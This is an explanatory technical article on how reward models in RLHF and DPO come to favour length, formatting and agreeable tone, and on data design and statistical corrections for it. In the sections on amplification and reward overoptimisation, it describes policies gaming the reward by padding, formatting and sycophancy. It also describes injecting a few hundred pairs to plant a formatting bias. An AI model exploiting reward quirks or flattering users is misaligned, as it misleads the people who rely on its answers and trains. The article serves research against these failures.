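# Keeping length, formatting and tone from driving reward models: data design and statistical adjustment

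## Preference pairs, reward models and the features they pick up

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's responses to prompts. Developers build one because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The reward model learns from many such choices, and developers then use its scores to select or train the language model that the public will use. The best-known form of this procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

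Reward model scores rarely depend on quality alone. Long answers, answers with headings and bullet points, and answers that agree with the user often score higher than equally good answers without those features. Length, formatting and tone are nuisance features here, meaning that designers do not want the reward to depend on them. A feature is spurious if it predicts the labels in the training data but does not itself make a response better.

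### From an annotator's choice to a score

Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread go stale?" Response A explains in two sentences that the starch in the crumb recrystallises. Response B gives the same explanation under a heading and adds a bulleted list of storage tips. An annotator picks B. The prompt, the two responses and the label "B preferred" make up one preference pair.

The label does not record why B won. The reason might have been the tips, the heading or the impression of effort that a longer answer gives. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe a label as "a situated record of comparative judgment" and not a direct measurement of quality. Labels usually come from paid annotators, often crowd workers or contractors, and their selection, training, pay and instructions all affect the result. Some datasets use no annotators. Of the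 three datasets that Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied in *A Long Way to Go*, one has human labels, one derives its labels from upvotes on a technical question site, and one pairs responses that a language model wrote under helpful and unhelpful instructions.

Random errors by individual annotators mostly cancel out as a dataset grows, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a bias shared by many annotators does not, and the reward model learns it. They suggest that stress during annotation could cause such a bias, but they have not yet tested this hypothesis. A shared preference for long or neatly formatted answers would affect the reward model's scores in the same way.

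To turn labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It makes the chance of preferring response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here x is the prompt, r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference in scores is the margin. A margin of 0 means an even chance, and a margin of 2 means about 88%. The network itself is often a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain. Training adjusts it to minimise the average of

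$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

over all pairs, where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong.

If the score were a weighted sum of measurable features, r = w·φ(x,y), the margin would be w·(φ(x,y⁺) − φ(x,y⁻)), and fitting the reward model would be logistic regression, without an intercept, on the feature differences between the two responses. Anything that depends only on the prompt cancels, so the data don't determine the absolute level of the scores. In this linear case, a pair also provides no information about the weight of a feature that has the same value in both responses. A real reward model also learns the features φ, so this last point doesn't hold exactly, but using any difference between chosen and rejected responses that helps predict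 the label still lowers the loss.

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest illustration. If the longer response wins 80% of the pairs, a reward model that only counts tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text) is 80% accurate. If every pair differs in length by exactly 100 tokens and the score is w times the token count, the loss is lowest when σ(100w) = 0.8. This gives a margin of ln 4, about 1.39, or roughly 0.014 points per token. The average loss falls from 0.69, the value for pure guessing, to 0.50. Nothing in the loss penalises this reliance on length. For a response 500 tokens longer than its rival, the margin is 6.9, and the model puts the odds in favour of the longer response at about a thousand to one, although no pair in the data had a gap of that size.

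Imbalances in real data are milder. In the datasets Singhal and colleagues studied, the longer response won between 55.7% and 63.1% of the time. These imbalances still matter because of how the scores are used later.

### How a policy uses the reward

The policy is the language model that developers select or train to obtain a high reward. The simplest way to use the reward is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the model, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, and a larger n makes the selection stronger.

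Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Since the reward model is only reliable on text similar to its training data, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

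The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from the starting model π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The ideal solution has a closed form, π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), which multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. It runs the closed form backwards. If a reward determines an optimal policy, a policy also implies a reward, namely β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry margin, which leaves a loss in the policy's own probabilities:

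$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)$$

Developers collect preference pairs, freeze a copy of the starting model as the reference, and train the policy on this loss as they would train a classifier. This removes a stage of training, but the same labels still enter the same logistic loss, so a feature that predicts the labels now shapes the policy directly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 paper on DPO and its relatives, reports that these methods also over-optimise, and that smaller models extrapolate more strongly on simple features such as length.

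### Why a small bias grows

The exponential factor explains how a slight preference among annotators can come to dominate the policy's output. Suppose short and long responses are equally good and equally common in the starting model's output, but annotators prefer the long ones 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model converts 55% into a score margin of 0.2. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a long response by e², about 7.4, and 88% of the policy's responses are now long. With β = 0.05, the figure is 98%. The size of the scores matters as much as their order, because multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) therefore notes that two reward models can produce different policies even if they rank every pair identically, a difference that a test of ranking accuracy cannot detect.

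Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect. If one response in ten is long and the long ones outscore all others, the highest-scoring of 16 samples will be long 81% of the time.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves in general that, under either method, an attribute becomes more common when it is over-represented among the responses that receive the most weight from the reward. Under weak optimisation, this depends on whether responses with the attribute score higher on average than those without it. Under strong optimisation, the average can mislead because a few responses with extreme scores may decide the outcome. Amplification also requires a starting model that produces both kinds of response.

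They tested the prediction on sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. As predicted, best-of-n selection made sycophancy more frequent on those prompts as n grew, and less frequent on the rest.

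Reward hacking is gaining reward without gaining the quality that the reward was meant to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the classic measurement of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty above). In their reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

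More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain in gold reward grew roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. By that formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by about 40%. Neither experiment includes biased labels, which are what concern designers of preference data. The gold model's scores define quality, so the labels contain no unwanted preference and hacking arises only from imperfect learning. When annotators prefer long answers, more of their labels only give a more precise estimate of that preference.

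### Two measures of dependence on style

RM-Bench is a test for reward models. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, built it from prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect response. In most of the benchmark the same language model, GPT-4o, wrote both, so a reward model cannot succeed by recognising the stronger author. For chat, the researchers induced factual errors in good answers and had people check them. For code and mathematics they sampled repeatedly and sorted the results with unit tests and known solutions. GPT-4o then rewrote the detailed, Markdown-formatted originals in two plainer styles, one detailed but without formatting and one short. Pairing three versions of the correct response with three of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt:

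| | Incorrect: short | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed, formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The correct response has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the same style as the incorrect one in Normal pairs, and the less elaborate style in Hard pairs. A model that scored responses only on how elaborate their style was would get 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard, and its average would be about 50%, the same as random guessing. The gap between Easy and Hard is therefore more informative than the average.

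In 2024 the model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) found a similar drop in *Patterning in Practice*, where the uncorrected reward model they trained on a standard public dataset scored 87.6%, 70.6% and 42.4%. How well the benchmark predicts a trained policy's behaviour is less certain. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between benchmark scores and performance on later tasks, which fell just short of statistical significance.

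The length-controlled win rate applies to policies. An ordinary win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's response to a fixed baseline's. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, the judge is itself a language model, and it favours long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect by changing only the prompt. The baseline, a version of GPT-4, scored 22.9% against its own standard answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Their length-controlled version uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. It narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6% and brought the ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where human users vote.

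The length-corrected result is still an estimate of something nobody observed. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the estimate requires both long and short responses from every model, and that AlpacaEval does not check for them. The correction also covers only length, so a policy can still gain from the judge's preference for formatting or a confident tone.

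### Design and adjustment

One type of remedy for these biases, data design, changes which comparisons are collected. Developers may show annotators two responses of equal length, ask them to judge correctness separately from presentation, or commission pairs that hold style fixed. This approach is appealing because, when the loss is viewed as a regression, the label on a pair of equally long responses carries no direct information about the value of length. However, it requires new annotation, and designers must decide in advance which features to control.

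Statistical adjustment changes the analysis but not the comparisons. Developers may give length its own term in the reward model and discard that term after training, or estimate how a finished model's scores rise with length and subtract the trend. Both methods take little effort and work on existing data, but they assume that the correction has the right mathematical form and that the data have overlap, meaning they include long and short responses of both good and poor quality. If every long answer in a dataset is also good, adjustment cannot determine whether annotators were rewarding length or quality.

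Several methods fall between data design and statistical adjustment. Balancing discards pairs until the longer response wins no more often than the shorter one. Reweighting keeps every pair but gives some more weight than others; Wang and colleagues calculate the weights from each pair's estimated effect on benchmark losses. Like design, both methods change the composition of the training data, but they need no new annotation. Other methods add artificial pairs. In the *RRM* method, Liu and colleagues combine a prompt with responses written for other prompts and label the new pairs by rule: an on-topic response beats an off-topic one, and two off-topic responses tie. These labels rely on an assumption about what annotators would have said instead of their actual judgement.

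## How a reward model comes to depend on length and format

A reward model's scores often correlate with length far more strongly than its training labels do. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt, scored them, and computed the correlation between score and length for each prompt. The correlation averaged 0.72 on WebGPT (human labels), 0.55 on Stack (upvotes) and 0.67 on RLCD (model-written pairs). Yet the imbalance in the labels was mild, with the longer response preferred in at most 63.1% of the pairs in any of the three datasets.

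A correlation between length and reward does not prove a fault, since a longer answer may contain more information. The trained policies provide stronger evidence. PPO training against the WebGPT reward model lengthened the average response from 100 to 230 tokens and raised the average reward by 0.82. But when responses from before and after training were compared within length bins 20 tokens wide, the weighted average gain was 0.02, or 2% of the total. The share of the gain that remained within bins was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where responses were already close to the length limit before training. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few responses from before training were as long as those from after it. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the two sets closer in length, the share was 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

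Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when a response reaches a target length L (156 tokens on WebGPT). Language-model judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model about as often as they preferred the policy trained on the learned reward: 56% against 58% on WebGPT, 64% against 63% on RLCD, and 59% against 58% on Stack. The judges' preference for longer responses cannot fully explain this. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens, while the longest of eight samples from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty rules out simple padding, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by describing more, which would make some of the extra length useful.

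The training records suggest that the dependence came from a small set of easy pairs that length could predict, which may have had a disproportionate influence on the scores. The researchers tracked each pair's margin over several epochs (passes through the data). Most margins stayed near zero, so the models learned little from most pairs. The longer response had won in most of the pairs with large positive margins, while the shorter response had won in most of those with large negative margins, where the model was confidently wrong. Balancing the data by length, which a later section covers, did not always remove the correlation.

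### Bold text, lists and a few hundred pairs

Formatting can acquire a similar influence from much smaller imbalances. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took responses that contained a feature such as bold text, removed the feature, and had several preference models compare the two versions. They used 200 pairs per feature. One of the models, FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, is a Bradley-Terry reward model whose training data they also examined, a collection of 700,000 pairs:

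| Feature | Share of chosen responses | Share of rejected responses | Version with the feature wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| List | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Link | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative opening ("Sure, ...") | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

In all six rows, the model's bias is in the same direction as the imbalance in the data. The win rates show how consistent the bias is, but not how large. Since the two versions are otherwise identical, even a tiny bonus for bold text would make the bold version win every pair if the model always applied it.

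Zhang and colleagues then created the bias deliberately. They took pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, deleted every pair that contained the feature, and added a few in which the formatted version of a response was preferred to the plain one. Without any added pairs, the reward model chose the bold version 57.5% of the time. This rose to 61% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data, 66% at 0.35% and 88% at 0.70%. For lists, adding 0.70% raised the win rate from 51% to 77.5%. The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs.

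Policies exploited these biases under every method the researchers tried. They trained one reward model with both kinds of added pair (0.7% bold and 1.4% list) and used it for best-of-n selection. As n grew from 1 to 256, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

Training changed the output more. The researchers started from a model that rarely used bold text and compared PPO with two forms of DPO. In offline DPO, the reward model ranks one batch of responses from the starting model. In iterative DPO, the policy generates new responses each round and trains on their rankings.

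| Policy | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |

Offline and iterative DPO used the same 60,000 prompts. After the first 20,000, the iterative policy was about as biased as the offline policy was after all 60,000. The later increase in bias therefore came from sampling the updated policy again, which gave the reward model more formatted responses to select from.

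A developer who looked only at the benchmark results in the last column would have found them reassuring. The length-controlled win rate corrects for length, but its judge is a version of GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo favoured bold text 89.5% of the time in the paired test. The bias also appeared without the injected pairs. An earlier public model, trained from the same starting point with iterative DPO, used bold text in 41.5% of its responses.

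### The weight that training settles on

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) derive how much weight a reward gives to a feature such as length from simple averages over the preference pairs. They assume the score is linear, w·φ, a weighted sum of features φ, and divide the features into those that make a response better and spurious ones. The loss on a pair is −log σ(βw·d), where d is the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. For an ordinary reward model, β is 1, while for DPO, β is the strength of the KL penalty and w is the change from the reference model.

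Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction of the average of

$$\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta\, w\cdot d)\big)\, d$$

The factor in brackets is the probability the model assigns to the wrong outcome, so a pair changes the weights less once the model predicts it well. All the weights start at zero, which makes the factor ½ for every pair, so the first step moves the weights in the direction of μ, the average of d. If chosen responses are longer on average, the length weight rises on that first step.

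As the margins grow, the factor falls approximately in a straight line, as ½ − βw·d/4. The error of this approximation is below 0.02 for margins up to 1 and below 0.12 for margins up to 2. Substituting it gives an average pull of (β/2)μ − (β²/4)Σw, where Σ is the matrix of average squares and products of the feature differences. Training settles where the pull is zero:

$$\Sigma\, w = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

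The labels affect this equation only through μ, because swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the sign of every difference but leaves the squares and products of the differences unchanged.

Now take just two features, quality (q) and length (ℓ). Scale them so that each difference has a variance of 1 when the two responses come in random order, and let ρ be the correlation between the differences. The length weight is then

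$$w_\ell = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_\ell-\rho\,\mu_q}{1-\rho^2}$$

Moya and colleagues call the contribution of μ_ℓ "mean bias" and the contribution of ρμ_q "correlation leakage". With β = 1, ρ = 0.5 and a mean quality difference of 0.4, the formula and its counterpart for quality give:

| Mean length difference | Length weight | Quality weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 |
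| 0 | −0.53 | 1.07 |

With a length weight of 0.27, the model predicts that a response has a 57% chance of beating an equally good one that is one unit shorter.

In the top row, mean bias contributes 0.80 and leakage contributes −0.53. Despite the name "leakage", a positive correlation between length and quality reduces the length weight here. If better responses tend to be longer, chosen responses will be somewhat longer even when annotators ignore length. The formula subtracts that expected excess, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and only the remaining 0.1 produces a length weight. In the bottom row, the chosen responses are better but no longer than the rejected ones, so the weight is negative, as if annotators disliked length.

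The same equation helps explain why so few added pairs were enough for Zhang and colleagues. Suppose a fraction ε of the pairs differ only in bold text, the bold version always wins, and no other pair contains bold text. The average difference in bold text and the average squared difference are then both ε. Dividing one by the other cancels ε, so the size of the fraction would not matter after complete training. Zhang and colleagues trained for only one epoch, which may be why larger fractions still had larger effects.

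### When the length weight should be zero

Moya and colleagues prove that a spurious feature "generically" receives a nonzero weight if its mean difference is nonzero or if it correlates with quality. "Generically" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so means and correlations picked at random from a continuous range would have zero probability of hitting one. The middle row of the table is an exception. Both conditions hold there, with a mean length difference of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5, but their contributions to the weight cancel exactly.

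This cancellation is the expected result for one important kind of data, although it appears in the proof as a coincidence. Suppose annotators follow a Bradley-Terry model in which only quality matters, so that the first response wins with probability σ(aD_q), where D_q is its advantage in quality. For small margins, the mean quality difference between chosen and rejected responses is about a/2. The mean length difference is about ρa/2, because length differs only to the extent that it accompanies quality. The two means therefore cannot vary independently, and a quality difference of 0.4 implies a length difference of 0.2, which is the zero case.

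The result also holds without the straight-line approximation. Suppose the quality weight has its true value, the length weight is zero, and the first response in a pair wins with probability p. Let D be the first response's features minus the second's. The pair changes the weights by (1 − p)D with probability p and by −pD with probability 1 − p. These changes average to zero for every pair, however length and quality are correlated, so training does not, on average, move the weights from those values.

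The theorem holds for arbitrary means and correlations, but annotators who care only about quality produce data in which these are constrained. The paper comes close to assuming such annotators. It assumes that human preferences stay the same when only the spurious features change, which would make the spurious weight zero if the labels were Bradley-Terry. Its motivating example violates this assumption, because the annotators prefer the longer of two equally good answers. Moya and colleagues correctly note that their theory requires only the statistics of the feature differences, not a Bradley-Terry annotator, but this does not establish which kinds of annotator produce a nonzero weight.

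In one simulation, Moya and colleagues test the clean case with five quality features, five correlated spurious features, and 10,000 pairs whose labels depend on quality alone. The overall size of the spurious weights rose early in training, passed the formula's prediction, then gradually fell, ending somewhat above it. They attribute the gap to margins that had grown too large for the approximation. Unfinished training could also contribute, as could sampling noise, since the combined size of five noisy estimates is always above zero.

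The two-feature example shows a similar rise and fall. Training starts in the direction of the means, 0.4 for quality and 0.2 for length, so length gains weight at half the rate of quality. Under the linearised equation, the length weight peaks at about 0.15, when the quality weight has reached 0.49, and then declines to zero. A developer who stops training at the peak keeps a length bias that the labels do not contain. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect.

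Even with complete training, several departures from the clean case bring the length weight back.

*Biased labels.* If annotators favor longer responses even when quality is equal, the reward model learns to do the same. The top row of the table shows what the equation predicts when annotators' choices depend on quality with a weight of 0.67 and on length with a weight of 0.27. In this case, the model has learned the annotators' preferences correctly, and the error is in using those preferences as a measure of quality.

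Even with clean labels, a reward model that has only a rough estimate of quality can come to depend on length, because length serves as a second, indirect measurement of quality. Suppose the model's quality feature equals true quality plus independent noise of the same variance. The mean differences remain 0.4 for quality and 0.2 for length, but the average square of the quality feature doubles. The quality weight falls from 0.80 to 0.34, and the length weight rises from zero to 0.23. Without any quality feature, the length weight would be 0.40.

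A reward model can learn to favour length because its functional form is wrong. Suppose annotators respond to which answer is better but not by how much, and better answers tend to be longer by a fixed amount. Length then matches the pattern of the labels more closely than a linear quality score does, so it receives a positive weight. But if the expected length difference rises linearly with the quality difference, the mean differences in length and quality stay in proportion, and the linearised length weight is still zero despite the mismatch.

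Poor representation probably explains much of what Moya and colleagues found in their larger experiments, where the labels were also free of direct bias. In one, a small neural network learned from pairs labelled according to a hidden quality value. Its inputs were ten noisy readings of that value and several spurious features, one of which tracked quality with far less noise than the readings did. The network relied heavily on the spurious features. When the researchers reversed the relation between these features and quality, its accuracy fell to about 25%, well below chance.

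In the other experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO to recommend hotels. The better hotel depended on price, distance, star rating and the amenities a guest needed. Building age, lobby size and number of employees did not matter, but the researchers computed them directly from the hotel's true value, so the model could use them in training to identify the better hotel. Accuracy was 92% on similar data, 74% when these attributes were unrelated to value and 64% when the relation was reversed. Real datasets can cause the same problem, because counting words is much easier than checking an argument. The near-zero margins that Singhal and colleagues found on most pairs fit this explanation, although mislabelled or evenly matched pairs would also produce them.

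The harm varies by task. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, trained Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on nine datasets with artificial shortcuts, such as an irrelevant date that appeared only in correct answers. They put the shortcut in either 10% or 90% of the training data and trained with DPO, a related method called KTO, or plain imitation of the correct answers. Accuracy was often lower at 90% than at 10%, most clearly when every chosen answer in the shortcut data was "no answer". In arithmetic, DPO and KTO did about as well at 90% as at 10%, or slightly better. A model that can already recognise a correct calculation may gain little from a shortcut, as in the zero case. But the comparison is weak evidence of robustness, because the cancellation of ε suggests that 10% could already be enough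 to teach the shortcut, which would reduce accuracy equally at both levels.

### Why more data from the same source does not help

Collecting more labels from biased annotators makes the estimate of their bias more precise but doesn't reduce the bias. In the two-feature example, increasing the number of pairs from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers the standard error of the length weight from about 0.07 to 0.007, but the weight stays at 0.27.

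Moya and colleagues express this by dividing the loss of performance on new data into two terms. The estimation term comes from having a finite sample and shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs. The shift term is the gap between the best weights for the new data and the weights that unlimited training data would produce. It does not depend on sample size. If the relation between quality and the labels stays the same, the change in the average log-likelihood is approximately

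$$\frac{\beta}{2}\, w_\ell\,\big(\mu_\ell^{\text{new}}-\mu_\ell^{\text{train}}\big)$$

A spurious weight therefore does little harm while new pairs resemble the training pairs, and a test on held-out data from the same source will not reveal it. With a length weight of 0.27, the average margin in the example is 0.35, of which length contributes 0.08. If the better response is shorter by 0.3 on average, length subtracts 0.08 and the average margin drops to 0.19. Optimising a policy can cause this kind of shift even when the prompts stay the same, because once the policy has learned to pad its answers, extra length no longer indicates extra content.

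In the neural-network experiment, Moya and colleagues increased the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, but accuracy under the reversed relation stayed at the same low level. Their proposed remedy, described in a later section, is to add pairs of equally good responses that differ in the spurious features.

This argument assumes that the features are fixed. A real reward model learns its features, so a larger dataset from the same source could also help it represent quality better and rely less on length as a substitute. That would not correct biased labels. In the neural-network experiment, noise in the inputs limited even this improvement.

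## When a feature counts as spurious, and what a correction assumes

A reward model may put positive weight on length because it has learned an error from its labels, or because useful answers often take more words. Preference pairs can fit both explanations equally well. Anyone who corrects for length therefore has to rely on knowledge of the annotators and the task to judge why longer answers win.

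### Three causal diagrams for length

A causal diagram connects variables with arrows from causes to effects. At least three different diagrams could explain data in which longer answers win more often than they lose.

In one causal diagram, annotators like length for itself. Quality and length each have an arrow to the preference, so the longer of two equally good answers tends to win. Holding length fixed means comparing answers of the same length, or calculating what would happen if their lengths were equal. In this diagram, doing so estimates the effect of quality without the bonus for length, which is what designers want if they regard length as a nuisance feature.

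Alternatively, length and quality may share a cause. Careful writers and strong language models tend to write better and longer answers, and annotators may respond only to the quality. The writer's care is then a confounder that makes length correlate with preference, even though adding words to an answer would change nobody's choice. If the analyst can measure quality, holding length fixed does not change the estimated effect of quality. If a reward model relies on length because it measures quality poorly, removing that reliance makes it less accurate on ordinary answers but protects it against padded ones.

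The hardest case is useful explanation that makes an answer longer. An arrow runs from the decision to explain to the extra words, and another from the extra words to a better answer, because the steps of an explanation take up space. Length is now a mediator, and holding it fixed blocks the path through which explaining does much of its good. What remains is the controlled direct effect. If Y(t, ℓ) is the preference that would result from explaining (t = 1) or not explaining (t = 0) with the length set to ℓ, it is

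$$\mathrm{CDE}(\ell) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y(1,\ell) - Y(0,\ell)\,]$$

The value can change with ℓ. In a 30-word answer, an explanation leaves less room for other content, while a 500-word answer without one has to fill the space with something else.

Dubois and colleagues base the length-controlled win rate on this quantity. In their analysis, the treatment is the choice of model and length is an "undesirable" mediator. Their regression assumes that length is undesirable and does not test it. They also acknowledge that comparing models as if their answers had equal length is a simplifying assumption. Papers disagree about where length belongs in the causal diagram. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) treats it as a confounder, and Dubois and colleagues use both terms.

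The share of an effect that occurs through length can vary widely between tasks. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, attributes 33% of an intervention's effect on quality scores to word count in one task and 73% in another, where the total effect was small. These percentages are valid only if nothing unmeasured affects both length and quality, but a writer's effort could easily affect both.

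Researchers can avoid part of this problem by setting the length themselves. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), training on style changed both the length of a model's answers and how much they disclosed. Because the training changed length, adjusting for length would have removed too much of the training's effect, so the researchers assigned target lengths instead. The gap in disclosure was about 22 points when the models chose their own length. It shrank to between 3 and 5 points at the two longer targets and was indistinguishable from zero at the two shorter ones. This shows that a change in length is enough to reproduce most of the gap, but it does not prove that the training worked through length.

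### An adjustment that removes real quality

Suppose each step of an explanation takes 40 words and raises the log-odds that annotators prefer the answer by 0.5, and annotators don't care about length itself. Model A's answers explain one, two or three more steps than model B's, equally often, and win 72% of comparisons. An analyst who records only word counts fits a logistic regression with one term for the model and one for the difference in length. The length coefficient is 0.0125 per word and the model coefficient is zero, so the length-controlled win rate is 50%.

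The 50% figure is correct as a controlled direct effect, because both models explain the same number of steps at equal length. But users receive the answers model A writes, which include the extra steps, and the adjustment has removed all of the advantage those steps provide.

Now suppose model C pads its answers by 40, 80 or 120 words without adding content, and annotators favor length itself, by 0.0125 per word. The lengths, the 72% win rate and the 50% corrected rate are the same as before, but this time the correction has removed only bias. No calculation on lengths and labels can distinguish the two cases, so someone has to read the extra words to see whether they add content.

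Liu and colleagues give a general argument of this kind in their work on the *RRM* method. Let S be the difference in quality between two responses and A the difference in some artefact, such as length or formatting. Suppose that only quality affects the label, so the first response wins with probability σ(β_s S + α). If the artefact always keeps step with quality, so that A = cS + d, then

$$\beta_s S + \alpha = (\beta_s - c)\,S + A + (\alpha - d)$$

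The right-hand side describes annotators who reward the artefact with a weight of 1, yet it predicts the same probability as the left-hand side for every pair in the data. With β_s = 1, c = 0.5 and both constants at zero, the two rewards are S and 0.5S + A. If a policy learns to raise A by 2 without improving quality, the first reward is the same for the padded and unpadded answers, while the second predicts that the padded one will win 88% of the time. The two rewards differ only on responses that the dataset lacks, and optimisation tends to produce such responses.

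Perfect correlation is an extreme case, and the proposition is only that the two accounts are "not always distinguishable". At a correlation of 0.99, they are distinguishable in principle if somebody has measured quality. But the standard errors of the weights are about seven times as large as with uncorrelated features, so reaching the same precision takes about 50 times as many pairs.

Liu and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with an assumption. They define an artefact as something that depends on the responses and not on the prompt, and they add rule-labelled pairs to break its link with the label. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) likewise assumes from the start that length and style have no influence on the true reward. Such methods can enforce a decision that length is spurious, but they don't test whether that decision is right.

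In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write answers under various instructions and judge them against its ordinary answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. But an answer pasted three times lost to the single copy, and answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. Length therefore seems to affect this judge's choices mainly through the information that comes with it.

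They also collected human votes, both against AlpacaEval's standard reference answers and against references of similar length to the answer under test:

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human win rate, standard reference | Length-controlled estimate | Human win rate, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

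The length-controlled estimate is meant to differ from a raw win rate, so the large gaps between the first two columns of figures are not good evidence of a fault in it, although Hu and colleagues read them that way. The last column is a better comparison, and it reduces the gaps from 24, 7 and 17 points to about 6, 2 and 10. The 10-point gap in the bottom row still suggests over-adjustment, since people preferred those answers even at similar length while the regression put them level with the reference. However, the last column uses different reference texts, which may differ in quality as well as length.

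### Responses as treatments

Causal inference provides a way to list the assumptions behind such analyses. The treatment, like a drug in a trial, is the pair of responses shown to an annotator, and the outcome is the annotator's label. Let Y_i(x, a, b) be the label that annotator i would give to responses a and b for prompt x. The dataset contains this label only for the pairs that the annotator saw. Predicting the rest with a reward model requires assuming consistency, unconfoundedness and overlap.

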